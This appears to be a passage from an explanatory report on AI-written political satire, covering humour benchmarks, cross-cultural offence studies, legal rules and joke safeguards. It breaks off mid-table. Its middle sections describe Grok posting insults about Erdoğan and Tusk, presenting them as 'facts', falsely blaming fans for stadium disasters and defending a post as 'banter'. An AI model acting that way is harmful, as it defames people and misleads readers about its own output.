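The researchers call their work a pilot, not a mature benchmark. Thirteen jokes across five kinds of Arabic can show that a type of failure exists, but not how common it is. The three models are also no longer the best available. ARHAHA 2026, a contest in writing Arabic jokes, may provide more evidence because it asks for original, safe and culturally grounded texts.

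Larger studies of Arabic that did not test jokes point to similar weaknesses. *Beyond Literal Meaning* (Thmer, Al-Laith and Shoaib, 2026) found that models often took Yemeni proverbs literally or misjudged the culture behind them. *Beyond Understanding* (2026) tested 22 models on figurative language, including Egyptian idioms. Seeing idioms in a sentence raised accuracy by 10.66%. Accuracy was 14.07% lower when models had to use an expression appropriately than when they had to understand it. A model writing satire has to use expressions, so tests of understanding probably overstate how well it would do.

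Even strong models can fail to write in the dialect requested. *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had to continue conversations in named dialects. A model acting as judge rated the quality of the results at 0.956, on a scale that appears to run to 1. But a program that identifies dialects matched the text to the right country only 45% of the time, and never for the United Arab Emirates, Libya, Sudan or Yemen. Some of these errors may be the program's own, because neighbouring dialects overlap. Still, a satirical piece could score well with the judge even if it made Sudan's president talk like an Egyptian, which Sudanese readers would probably notice.

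Training on more dialect data helped some dialects more than others. For one model, the share of Moroccan text that the program recognised rose from 18.2% to 56.3%, but Syrian text still drifted towards a general Levantine dialect or formal Arabic. Language also affects filters. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) found a gap between English and Arabic in how well harmful humour is detected.

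### Romanian satire without Romanian readers

A good test of political satire in another language would have local readers compare a model's satire with local satirists' work. Dobre and Gross (2025) did part of this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Satire Against Human-Written Content*. They coded the subjects, structure and types of humour of 160 articles from *Times New Roman*, a Romanian satirical website. Pure amusement was the most common effect they assigned to the titles, but they coded 40 of the 160 as causing irritation or discomfort. They then put the patterns they found into instructions for Claude, which wrote 20 satirical articles.

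DeepSeek, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini scored Claude's articles and 20 human ones from 1 to 10. The scoring form included cultural relevance and originality, but the published scores cover only how funny the titles were. Gemini gave a 10 to 85% of Claude's titles and 65% of the human ones. ChatGPT gave a 9 or 10 to 75% of Claude's titles and 55% of the human ones, and Claude gave a 9 or 10 to 95% of its own titles and 85% of the human ones. DeepSeek scored the two sets about equally.

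The main weakness is that no human readers rated the model-written satire. The favourable scores came from models, so they don't establish that Romanians would find it funny, accurate or acceptable. A model that misunderstands Romanian politics could also write a joke containing a mistake and then miss the mistake when judging it.

Claude's preference for its own titles is more likely to come from a shared preference for fluent, familiar phrasing than from recognising them, and Dobre and Gross suggest something similar. When they asked the four models which titles were machine-written, only 13 of the models' 80 verdicts on Claude's 20 titles were correct.

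The paper's figures also conflict, so the size of the models' preference is uncertain. The paper reports that 56.2% of Claude's titles received a 9 or 10 across all four judges. But based on the percentages for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, the average would be nearly 64% even if DeepSeek had never given a 9 or 10.

There is even less evidence about political humour in other languages. *Chumor 2.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on explaining jokes from Ruo Zhi Ba, a Chinese forum known for absurd puzzles and culturally specific humour, but it did not test political satire or joke writing. MWAHAHA included Spanish and Chinese headlines, but its voters did not rate offence. Nobody appears to have asked local readers how offensive they find model-written jokes about politicians in Chinese, Spanish or an Indian language.

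### What people in 21 countries found offensive

The best comparison across countries covers social media comments instead of jokes. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person labelled 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

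Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels. Each shares its region with at least one other country in the study whose raters didn't. This is a reason to doubt general claims about what "Arabs" or "Latin Americans" find offensive.

The comments were not typical of what people read online. Davani and colleagues chose half of them because earlier raters had given them middling toxicity scores, which suggests disagreement. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. All the comments were in English, and the raters had to say they read and wrote it well. In Egypt or China, such people are unlikely to be typical readers of local satire. The results show that judgements differ between countries, but a model can't use them to predict how Egyptians would react to a joke about their president.

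Raters could answer "I do not understand this message." Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6% of items, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the study's East Asian region. North Americans are unlikely to understand English comments worse than everyone else, so raters elsewhere may have been less willing to admit confusion, or may not have noticed what they had missed. The study can't separate these explanations, but the second would be a problem for any survey about jokes, because a reader who takes "cousins" to mean an ethnic group doesn't feel confused and will confidently rate a joke that the writer never intended.

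Davani and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), authority, loyalty and purity. They found that individuals' values shaped the regional differences in what people considered offensive. Readers who value authority might dislike the joke about the missing president because it mocks a head of state, and those who value purity might object to its religious reference. The study included no jokes that could test this, but people with these values live in every country.

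### Disagreement within a country

Even a real difference between two national averages may be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose people in country $A$ rate a joke's offensiveness at 2.5 on average and people in country $B$ at 2.0. Assume that both sets of ratings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a random person from $A$ is more offended than a random person from $B$ is

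$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.64,$$

where $\mu$ is a country's average, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With these invented figures, someone who assumed that the person from $A$ would be more offended would be wrong in more than a third of cases.

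This kind of disagreement is common in real ratings. HaHackathon's raters were all American but agreed only moderately about offence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that several people had each labelled "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech". The labellers disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts. In a separate test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts with the final label "offensive", compared with 35.5% of the "normal" ones. Keeping only the majority label hides this disagreement, as would averaging HaHackathon's scores.

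Asking the people a text targets is a sensible improvement, but they don't always judge it more strictly than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members and non-members of targeted groups. Non-members rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A rule written by outsiders could therefore let through some jokes that hurt the target and block others that the target would accept.

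Members of a group also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that some members of a group have reclaimed, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides the differences among insiders. It also cites a cross-cultural study by Lee and colleagues in which raters in different countries disagreed substantially, partly because they interpreted sarcasm differently. Some apparent national differences in what people find offensive may therefore be differences in whether readers noticed the joke.

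People who share a language can also disagree about what is offensive. *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of online discussions in several languages, reports only fair to moderate agreement among raters about toxicity. Its Arabic raters came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan, which the researchers suggest may have added to the variation. A label such as "safe for Arabic readers" would hide any disagreement among the three groups.

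Collecting better data would be difficult. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a study of offensive hand gestures in 85 countries, found recruiting raters in every country too complex, so it grouped the countries into the United Nations' 22 subregions. Its 268 raters came from 51 countries, and five people from the relevant subregion judged each gesture in each country. Studies of jokes could usefully copy its instructions. Raters were asked about other people's reactions, as in HaHackathon's question about general offence, and were told to take into account religion, generation and minority views.

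Answering that question could help a model revise a joke without weakening its criticism. In the joke about the missing president, changing "cousins" to "nephews" would remove the ethnic reading and keep the charge of nepotism. Dropping "on the third day" would make the religious reference less obvious, but the joke would be somewhat less funny. No small edit would satisfy readers who object to any mention of the president's death, because the joke is about an office denying it.

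## What happened when chatbots insulted real leaders in public?

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted obscene insults about the leaders of Turkey and Poland. The insults were public because Grok posts its replies to users on the social network X. Both governments reacted within a day. Few of the insults seem to have been jokes. In 2026, officials in Switzerland and Britain objected to posts that Grok wrote after users had asked for a "roast" or for "vulgar" comments, and those cases are more informative about humour.

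### Turkey and Poland

In Turkey, users asked Grok about political and religious figures. According to the news site Bianet, it answered with vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content*, in Hürriyet Daily News, lists three suspected offences: insulting Atatürk's memory, defaming Erdoğan and publicly denigrating religious values.

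An Ankara court issued a blocking order on 9 July. Bianet called it a nationwide ban on Grok, but Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) describes a block on only some Grok content. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) supports Reuters' account, reporting that the authorities had identified about 50 posts and that people in Turkey could still use Grok afterwards.

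Some accounts give misleading dates. Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan* puts the start of the investigation on Monday 7 July, before the posts that Hürriyet Daily News dates to late on 8 July. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of reports on Grok, is dated August 2026, but its contents are a year older, so the date does not indicate a second Turkish investigation. One item covers the resignation of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, which Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) places on 9 July 2025.

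In Poland, users asked Grok about Prime Minister Donald Tusk, his main opponent Jarosław Kaczyński and the late Pope John Paul II, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. Polskie Radio's *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (2025) reports that Grok responded to provocative questions by calling Tusk a traitor and a sexual slur, and accusing him of selling the country to Germany. When a user asked neutrally whether Tusk was a traitor, Grok attributed the idea to right-wing media and said there was hypocrisy on both sides.

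Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said he was "disgusted" and warned that the country could ban X. On 9 July he asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) links the complaint to the insults against Polish politicians, while Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* links it to Grok's antisemitic posts from the same days. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission took Poland's concerns extremely seriously and that X had a duty to deal with such risks. It appears that Poland did not ban X and that the Commission did not issue a decision on these posts.

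None of these reports mentions a user asking for a joke. Grok also presented the insults as true, and when asked whether it was biased against Tusk, it wrote that it was giving "facts". Satirists, by contrast, usually defend themselves by arguing that nobody should take their words literally. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how states respond to insults from a machine than of how models write satire.

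### What xAI changed

xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok's text replies for a time and changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with every request. An update the previous weekend had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Michigan Public reports that xAI removed this line on 8 July.

In a later, more detailed explanation, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That was 8 a.m. to midnight on 8 July in Warsaw and 9 a.m. to 1 a.m. the next day in Ankara, which fits the reported timing of the insults in both countries.

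xAI removed instructions selectively to find out which ones had caused the behaviour. Willison (2025) quotes the three it blamed. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

The instruction about tone best explains the Polish posts, because Grok answered hostile questions with insults and a neutral question in a measured way. Musk made a similar point when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". But the company was testing its own product, and its tests don't explain why the model could produce such insults. Šuppa and colleagues gave RAGthoven instructions that had the opposite effect, steering it away from people and towards killer robots and cookies.

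xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new system prompt. It did not give up on political incorrectness. The Decoder reports that the instructions for the next model, Grok 4, again allowed well-supported "politically incorrect statements".

### Roasts on request

On 10 March 2026, a Swiss pensioner asked Grok for a vulgar roast of the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (Hirt and Luthi, 2026) reports that Grok used expletives about her and her work, then asked whether he wanted something more extreme or a different target. The pensioner had deleted the exchange by 12 March. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult against persons unknown. Her spokesperson said she did so partly to take a stand against misogyny. Bern prosecutors opened an investigation, according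 to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*, but no outcome appears to be public.

Unlike the Turkish and Polish questions, this prompt asked for humour, since a roast is a comic form, and Grok did mention the minister's work. But the complaint concerns sexist abuse. Like the accent joke, such abuse attacks a person for who they are, and it could be aimed at any woman in office. Asking for a roast doesn't turn abuse into satire, although it makes it harder to argue that the chatbot misunderstood the user.

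In Britain, users were asking Grok for "vulgar" comments at about the same time. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes profane and racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died, although inquests in 2016 had found unlawful killing. When a user with a Celtic-branded account told Grok not to hold back about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rival, it blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster.

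Ilsley, in *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X over posts*, quotes a user's request to "vulgarly roast" the Liverpool footballer Diogo Jota, who died in a car crash with his brother in 2025. The user called Jota his brother's killer. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X. The posts mock the dead and make false claims about who was to blame, two faults also found in the earlier derailment jokes.

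The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". X deleted the ones Sky News reported. Some requests for "vulgar" comments got no reply, so X may have been filtering certain words. When users objected, Grok wrote that football fans weren't a protected group under hate-speech law and that the post was exaggerated "football banter". The post could still be unlawful even if Grok was right about hate speech, because British prosecutors have pursued fans for chants mocking the Hillsborough disaster.

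The prominent Grok cases since then have been about images. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over sexualised pictures in November 2026. No later case about a text joke that a user requested seems to have become public by early December.

People may be less tolerant of insults from a machine than of the same insults from a person. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* cites a survey in which 61% of Americans said free expression should cover insults to the US flag, but only a minority thought AI models should be able to produce content that offends the flag or their religion. This is compatible with the experiments in which a "written by AI" label barely changed how funny people found harmless jokes, because the survey respondents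 were judging what models should be allowed to write, not whether a particular joke was funny or offensive.

### Comedy that nobody checks first

A similar problem arose before Grok, though it didn't involve a political leader. *Nothing, Forever*, an endless machine-written parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began streaming on the video site Twitch in December 2022. In February 2023, Twitch suspended it for 14 days after its main character made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine. The creators said they had switched to an older language model during an outage and had wrongly believed that a content filter was running. The incident showed how one technical change could put an offensive joke in front of an audience before any person had read it.

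AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own, can now publish in the same way. In *Refusal is Not Safety!*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 30,000 posts collected before February 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Other researchers had already labelled the posts by subject and by five levels of toxicity, and Cui and colleagues labelled whether each one was humorous. More than half of the unsafe posts about politics were humorous, and the same was true of those about identity and socialising.

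That figure doesn't establish that joking makes a political post more dangerous. Suppose 60 of 100 political posts are humorous and that one post in ten is unsafe whether or not it contains a joke. Six of the ten unsafe posts will then be humorous, even though humour adds no risk at all. What matters is how often humorous and serious posts are unsafe, written as

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{humorous})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{serious}).$$

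Across all subjects combined, Cui and colleagues found that humorous posts were unsafe more often than other posts. Part of this association may come from the labels. It was especially strong at a toxicity level called "Edgy", a word people often use for a certain kind of joke. If labellers called irreverent posts edgy, and the same posts were later labelled humorous, the two labels would overlap by definition. Humorous posts made up a smaller share of posts at the highest toxicity levels, though still more than 20%.

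The label "politics" also covers much more than jokes about real leaders. The study is best read as evidence that agents post unsafe humour without anyone trying to provoke it, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would insult a president.

### Insult and parody in law

Turkey has a separate offence of insulting the president, Article 299 of the penal code, which Mediaite names as a basis for the order against Grok. It carries one to four years in prison, with a longer sentence for public insults. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the article in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021). Şorli had received a suspended sentence of more than 11 months for two Facebook posts, one of which included a cartoon of Barack Obama kissing Erdoğan, who was wearing a dress. The Court held that a head of state should not have special protection from criticism. It found that Turkey had violated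 Şorli's freedom of expression and called on the country to bring Article 299 into line with the European Convention on Human Rights.

Four years later, Turkish prosecutors were still pursuing insults to Erdoğan, and they investigated Grok. The judgment would give a strong defence to someone who published a satirical cartoon of him, but less help to someone who published obscene abuse with no political point. It doesn't decide whether a chatbot's operator could rely on the same freedom.

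German law also gives politicians extra protection, but the offence is narrower. Section 188 of the criminal code has covered insults since 2021, and the penalty is up to three years in prison. The insult must be public, relate to the politician's position and be capable of seriously hindering their public work. The section also punishes damaging factual claims that the speaker can't prove. The joke that a minister "cancelled the track inspection to pay for his flight" would therefore be riskier than the one about him avoiding his own trains.

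German courts separate a satirical text's message from its comic form and allow more exaggeration in the form, but they still set limits. In 1987, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a conviction over cartoons that showed the Bavarian premier, Franz Josef Strauss, as a copulating pig, because they attacked his human dignity. In 2016, the comedian Jan Böhmermann read an obscene poem about Erdoğan on television. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case, but a Hamburg court banned him from repeating most of the poem. Germany later abolished its special offence of insulting foreign heads of state.

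The United States protects much more satire. A mock advertisement in *Hustler* had the preacher Jerry Falwell describe drunken incest with his mother, and he won damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a year after the Strauss case, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure can win such a case only over a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. The advertisement did not qualify because nobody could reasonably have believed it.

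A roast like the one of Keller-Sutter would probably be lawful in the United States if it contained only crude opinion. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, of the Future of Free Speech think tank, told Swissinfo that offensive speech about politicians has more legal protection there, while in Switzerland protection would depend on the message. Keller-Sutter's ministry considers vulgar insults a crime and says they are not covered by free expression.

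Grok's false claims about Hillsborough would be harder to defend as parody in any country, because some readers could believe them. But defamation law usually protects identifiable people, so a claim about thousands of unnamed fans might not give any one of them grounds to sue.

### Does a machine-written joke need a label?

The European Union's AI Act regulates disclosure but sets no standard for whether a joke is insulting. Two rules in Article 50 are relevant, and people easily confuse them because only one mentions satire.

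The satire exception applies to deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic but false images, audio or video. Anyone using AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, but if the deepfake is part of an evidently satirical work, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil it. A written joke isn't a deepfake, so it doesn't need the exception.

The rule for text applies to anything machine-written that is published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The publisher must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A comedy site that edits a model's headlines would normally meet both conditions. An automated account that posts satire nobody has reviewed would not. To avoid disclosure, its operator would have to argue that the account's purpose is to amuse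 people, not inform them.

That argument is weaker for satire than for puns, since good satire often informs readers about a policy. No court appears to have decided which jokes the rule covers. The rule also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a model's joke about a minister for fun would not have to label it.

### Who could be liable?

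A court can block a post without identifying its author, which helps explain how a Turkish court could act within a day. Punishing someone is harder, because offences such as insult generally require intent and a language model can't stand trial.

In the Swiss case, the user asked for vulgar insults about a named person and then shared the result, according to Swissinfo. World Radio Switzerland reports that there is no clear case law, but that a professor at the University of St. Gallen considers the user the most likely person to face prosecution. Someone who asked for a gentle joke and received a slur would have a much better defence, unless they then published it.

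The platform could also be liable. Hirt and Luthi explain that under Swiss law, a person responsible for publication who intentionally fails to prevent the release of offensive material can face up to three years in prison or a fine. In her complaint, Keller-Sutter asks prosecutors to examine whether those responsible at X knew or intended that people could use Grok to commit offences, or neglected a duty of care. Proving intent over one post among millions would be difficult, but easier if the company had ignored repeated warnings about the same kind of request.

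In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects platforms from claims over information that someone else provided. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar exemption for material from users. When Grok writes a post, the company can't as easily say that it came from someone else. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but his remark was not a ruling.

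Britain's Online Safety Act could cover a chatbot's roast on X but not the same roast in a private chat. The Act applies to X because users share content there, and the maximum fine for a breach is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Reason (2026), an American libertarian magazine, estimated that this could cost X more than $380 million. In February 2026, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, explained that the Act only partly covers chatbots. According to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, Ofcom could not investigate xAI for providing Grok, because that service did not let users share content with each other or search the web in the way the Act requires.

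Developers have faced a few court cases over false statements by their chatbots, with mixed results. In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled against a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. The journalist had not believed the answer, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Later that year, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. Both cases concerned statements of fact, so neither shows how a court would treat a cruel joke written by a model.

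Cases about images may establish wider rules. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a High Court claim by the British MP Jess Asato that tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised pictures its users generate. In Germany, *KI ohne Verantwortung?* (Beck and Nussbaum, 2026) examines how far criminal law can reach a company that designs the generator, runs it and spreads the results. The American attorneys general base their suits on the companies' failure to build in safeguards. A similar argument about text would meet stronger free-speech objections, because a safeguard strict enough to stop every insulting roast would also stop some lawful satire.

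It is also unclear how a court would decide whether a model's text is satire. A test based on what a reasonable reader would understand works for machine-written jokes as well as human ones. If the author's purpose matters, a court would probably have to look at the user's purpose instead. The Swiss user told a newspaper that his request was a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do, which would make it hard for him to argue that he was criticising the minister's policies.

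## Which safeguards have been tested, and how well do they work?

A developer can try to stop the accent joke at five points: the jokes a model learns from, the instructions it receives, the choice among its drafts, the check on the finished joke, and the conversation with the person who requested it. In *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, Veale (2024) divides such measures into inner regulation, which limits what a system can write, and outer regulation, which checks a finished text and can block it before anyone sees it.

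Researchers have tried most of these safeguards only on general jokes. A few systems worked with news headlines, some of them political, but no published test has measured whether a safeguard made political satire less offensive.

| Point | Safeguard | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove offensive jokes | General jokes, with political ones taken out |
| Instructions | Ask for an inoffensive joke | General jokes from Reddit |
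| Instructions | Ban stereotypes and jokes that target people | News headlines, some political, scored only for funniness |
| Choice of draft | Subtract points for stereotypes | Nothing yet |
| Check | Have a model detect harmful jokes | General jokes in English and Arabic |
| Conversation | Have a model explain the offence | A handful of general jokes |

### Cleaning the training data

A model that never reads insulting jokes should be less likely to write them. Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues (2024), in *CleanComedy*, put this idea into practice in English and Russian. For English they pooled seven collections that list about 459,000 jokes between them, many of them duplicates, and then filtered them in steps:

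1. They deleted exact copies and very short or long texts.
2. They ran Detoxify, a program that scores toxicity, and deleted the jokes it flagged.
3. They compared the jokes' meanings and deleted near-copies.
4. A second classifier labelled each remaining joke "politics", "neutral", "offending", "alcohol", "drugs" or "racist". They deleted everything labelled political, offending or racist.
5. They grouped the rest by topic and deleted groups on sensitive subjects, including religion, funerals, nations and disabilities.

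The filtering left 44,481 English jokes and 40,926 Russian ones. The fourth step removes good political satire along with bad. One Russian joke labelled "politics" expresses the wish that elected representatives had to answer for what they do after an election instead of what they say before it. It criticises politicians' conduct without insulting anyone's identity, but the filter removes it just as it would a racist joke.

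Volunteers rated 100 jokes from each of six sources, with at least three people rating each joke. They scored funniness from 1 to 5 and said whether they found the text "vulnerable or inappropriate".

| Source of the jokes | Funniness, English | Inappropriate, English | Funniness, Russian | Inappropriate, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered collection | 2.72 | 26.1% | 2.77 | 20.9% |
| Filtered collection | 2.96 | 11.4% | 2.84 | 11.4% |
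| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on filtered jokes | 2.11 | 13.4% | 1.68 | 4.0% |
| The same, with extra training on human humour scores | 2.02 | 15.4% | 1.74 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version | 2.65 | 4.0% | 2.07 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 9.3% | 2.38 | 4.7% |

The filter roughly halved the share of inappropriate jokes, and the filtered collection was no less funny. But the models trained on it did badly. In English, raters found their jokes less funny than those of Meta's chat version and called them inappropriate more than three times as often. Vikhorev and colleagues had started from a Llama model without Meta's chat training, and training on filtered jokes evidently didn't make up for that. They didn't train a second model on the unfiltered jokes, so the filter's own effect on the model can't be measured.

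The extra training stage raised the probability of jokes that people had found funny, but it did not penalise offensive ones. The small rise in inappropriate English jokes after that stage could be chance. Most of the raters were in their twenties and hardly any were native English speakers, so the English ratings are a weak guide to what English-speaking readers would accept.

Later developers have tried training models on newly written clean jokes instead of filtering old ones. Ajayi and Mitra trained HumorGen this way, but it still wrote the joke about Ethiopian hygiene.

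General safety training is another safeguard built into the model itself. Veale points out that it makes insults less likely, but that a cleverly worded request can still produce them.

Newer models seem to write fewer stereotyped jokes. Cui and colleagues asked five models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5-mini, to continue humorous texts, much as Dogra and colleagues had with older models. Between 3% and 7% of the results contained a stereotype and between 3% and 10% were toxic, according to labels that GPT-5.1 proposed and human experts reviewed. Dogra and colleagues' averages were 58% and 35%, but they had picked setups likely to produce stereotypes and used a different judge. Better training probably explains some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these two studies.

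### Asking for an inoffensive joke

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt. Dogra and colleagues gave two of their models the same kind of joke setups as before and told them to complete the joke "without being offensive".

| Model | Stereotyped, ordinary prompt | Stereotyped, inoffensive prompt | Toxic, ordinary prompt | Toxic, inoffensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.9% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 46.3% |
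| Ministral 8B | 60.9% | 43.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |

Stereotyped jokes became 15% less common in one model and 28% less common in the other, but toxicity barely changed. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humour comes partly from what the models have learned about jokes, and not only from deliberately imitating an offensive style.

A simpler explanation for the toxicity result is that the researchers removed setups containing stereotypes but not toxic ones, and judged setup and punchline together. A joke with an insulting setup may count as toxic even if its punchline is kind, so the instruction may have improved the punchlines more than the table shows.

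The remaining stereotypes matter most in systems that write several drafts and pick one. If each of five punchlines independently had a 43.9% chance of containing a stereotype, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. The real figure would be lower because punchlines for the same setup tend to resemble each other, but a judge that rates stereotyped jokes higher would still often have one to pick. The comparison also leaves out humour scores, so it doesn't show whether the inoffensive jokes were less funny.

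Adding safety examples to a prompt can make jokes much worse. Cui and colleagues showed three models pairs of texts labelled safe and unsafe, and told the models to stay humorous and safe. Toxicity and stereotypes fell slightly, but the models refused more often and their replies became much less funny. The test used hostile requests meant to draw out harmful content, and these drawbacks might be smaller for ordinary requests, such as a joke about a budget.

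### Banning jokes about people

RAGthoven's instructions are much more specific than "without being offensive". Besides slurs and stereotypes, they forbid "mocking victims", which would rule out the joke about three fewer passengers claiming for the delay. The planning instructions also list an unsafe target among the mistakes to look out for and require the model to write a reminder about safe targets. The writing instructions again tell the model to avoid targeting people or groups.

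With these safety rules, RAGthoven still shared first place in MWAHAHA with the organisers' simply prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three languages, though its ratings were slightly lower in English and Chinese. We can't tell from the ranking whether the rules made the jokes less funny or less offensive. Šuppa and colleagues submitted jokes written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two systems differed in their models as well as their instructions, and voters judged only funniness. The ten versions of RAGthoven varied in such things as the number of drafts and the use of example jokes, but its builders never compared the system with and without its safety rules.

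Language models can still satirise institutions when they are banned from targeting people. For a headline about Ryanair cutting a million seats in Spain, one version of RAGthoven joked that the airline would introduce a "Standing Class". For one about the European Union's attempt to regulate AI, another version joked that the rules were on a website that asks visitors to prove they aren't robots, and that only the robot got in.

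Satire of politicians is harder to preserve, because a model that followed the rule strictly would have to rewrite the railway joke without the minister.

> The ministry did want to send someone by train, but the summit was this week.

This version still mocks the late trains but no longer criticises the man who runs them and chose to fly. A joke about a president who gives government jobs to his cousins would lose its subject. A ban on targeting people therefore allows satire of policies and institutions but removes satire that holds individuals responsible. RAGthoven only tells the model to "avoid" such targets, so a model might make exceptions for ministers. There are too few published examples to establish how often this happens.

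A narrower rule could ban jokes about victims and group identity but allow jokes about conduct in office. Researchers could easily test it by having the same model write jokes about political headlines under each rule, then asking readers how sharp and how insulting they find the jokes.

ARHAHA, the Arabic joke-writing contest, goes further than RAGthoven. Its organisers, researchers at King Saud University, require every joke to keep a benign tone and to be surprising or playful "without causing harm, discomfort, or disrespect". Entries may not negatively stereotype people on grounds such as political affiliation, or insult or defame identifiable individuals. The rules allow jokes about misunderstandings between dialects as long as nobody looks inferior. In the organisers' example, a woman from Qassim, in Saudi Arabia, asks an Egyptian mother whether her lost daughter is thin. The mother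 takes the local word for "thin" to mean "chicken" and replies that her daughter is a human being.

The organisers link their rule to benign violation theory, but the theory doesn't forbid disrespect, and many readers find disrespect towards a minister harmless. The railway joke might pass the rule on individuals because its criticism is mild, but fail the rule on tone because the minister would feel uncomfortable. The contest can't measure the effect of these rules because every entrant has to follow them.

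### Subtracting points for stereotypes

Systems that write many drafts can also apply a safeguard when choosing among them. Tikhonov and Ivanov chose their contest jokes with a judge trained on votes from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare two jokes. The judge correctly predicted 77% of other votes on that site and 61% of choices in each of two other collections. Their entry ranked joint first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

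This method avoids offensive jokes only to the extent that voters disliked them. Visitors to Humor Arena could also mark both jokes as bad, but Tikhonov and Ivanov discarded those votes when they trained the judge, so someone who found both jokes disgusting had no influence on it.

A developer could add a penalty for stereotypes. With $H(j)$ for the humour score of joke $j$, $S(j)$ for its stereotype score and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty, the system would choose

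$$j^*=\underset{j\in\mathcal{J}}{\arg\max}\;\big[H(j)-\lambda S(j)\big].$$

Here is the effect on the five invented punchlines about why the minister flew to the rail summit. The judge added a small bonus to the scores of punchlines that used stereotypes.

| Punchline | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
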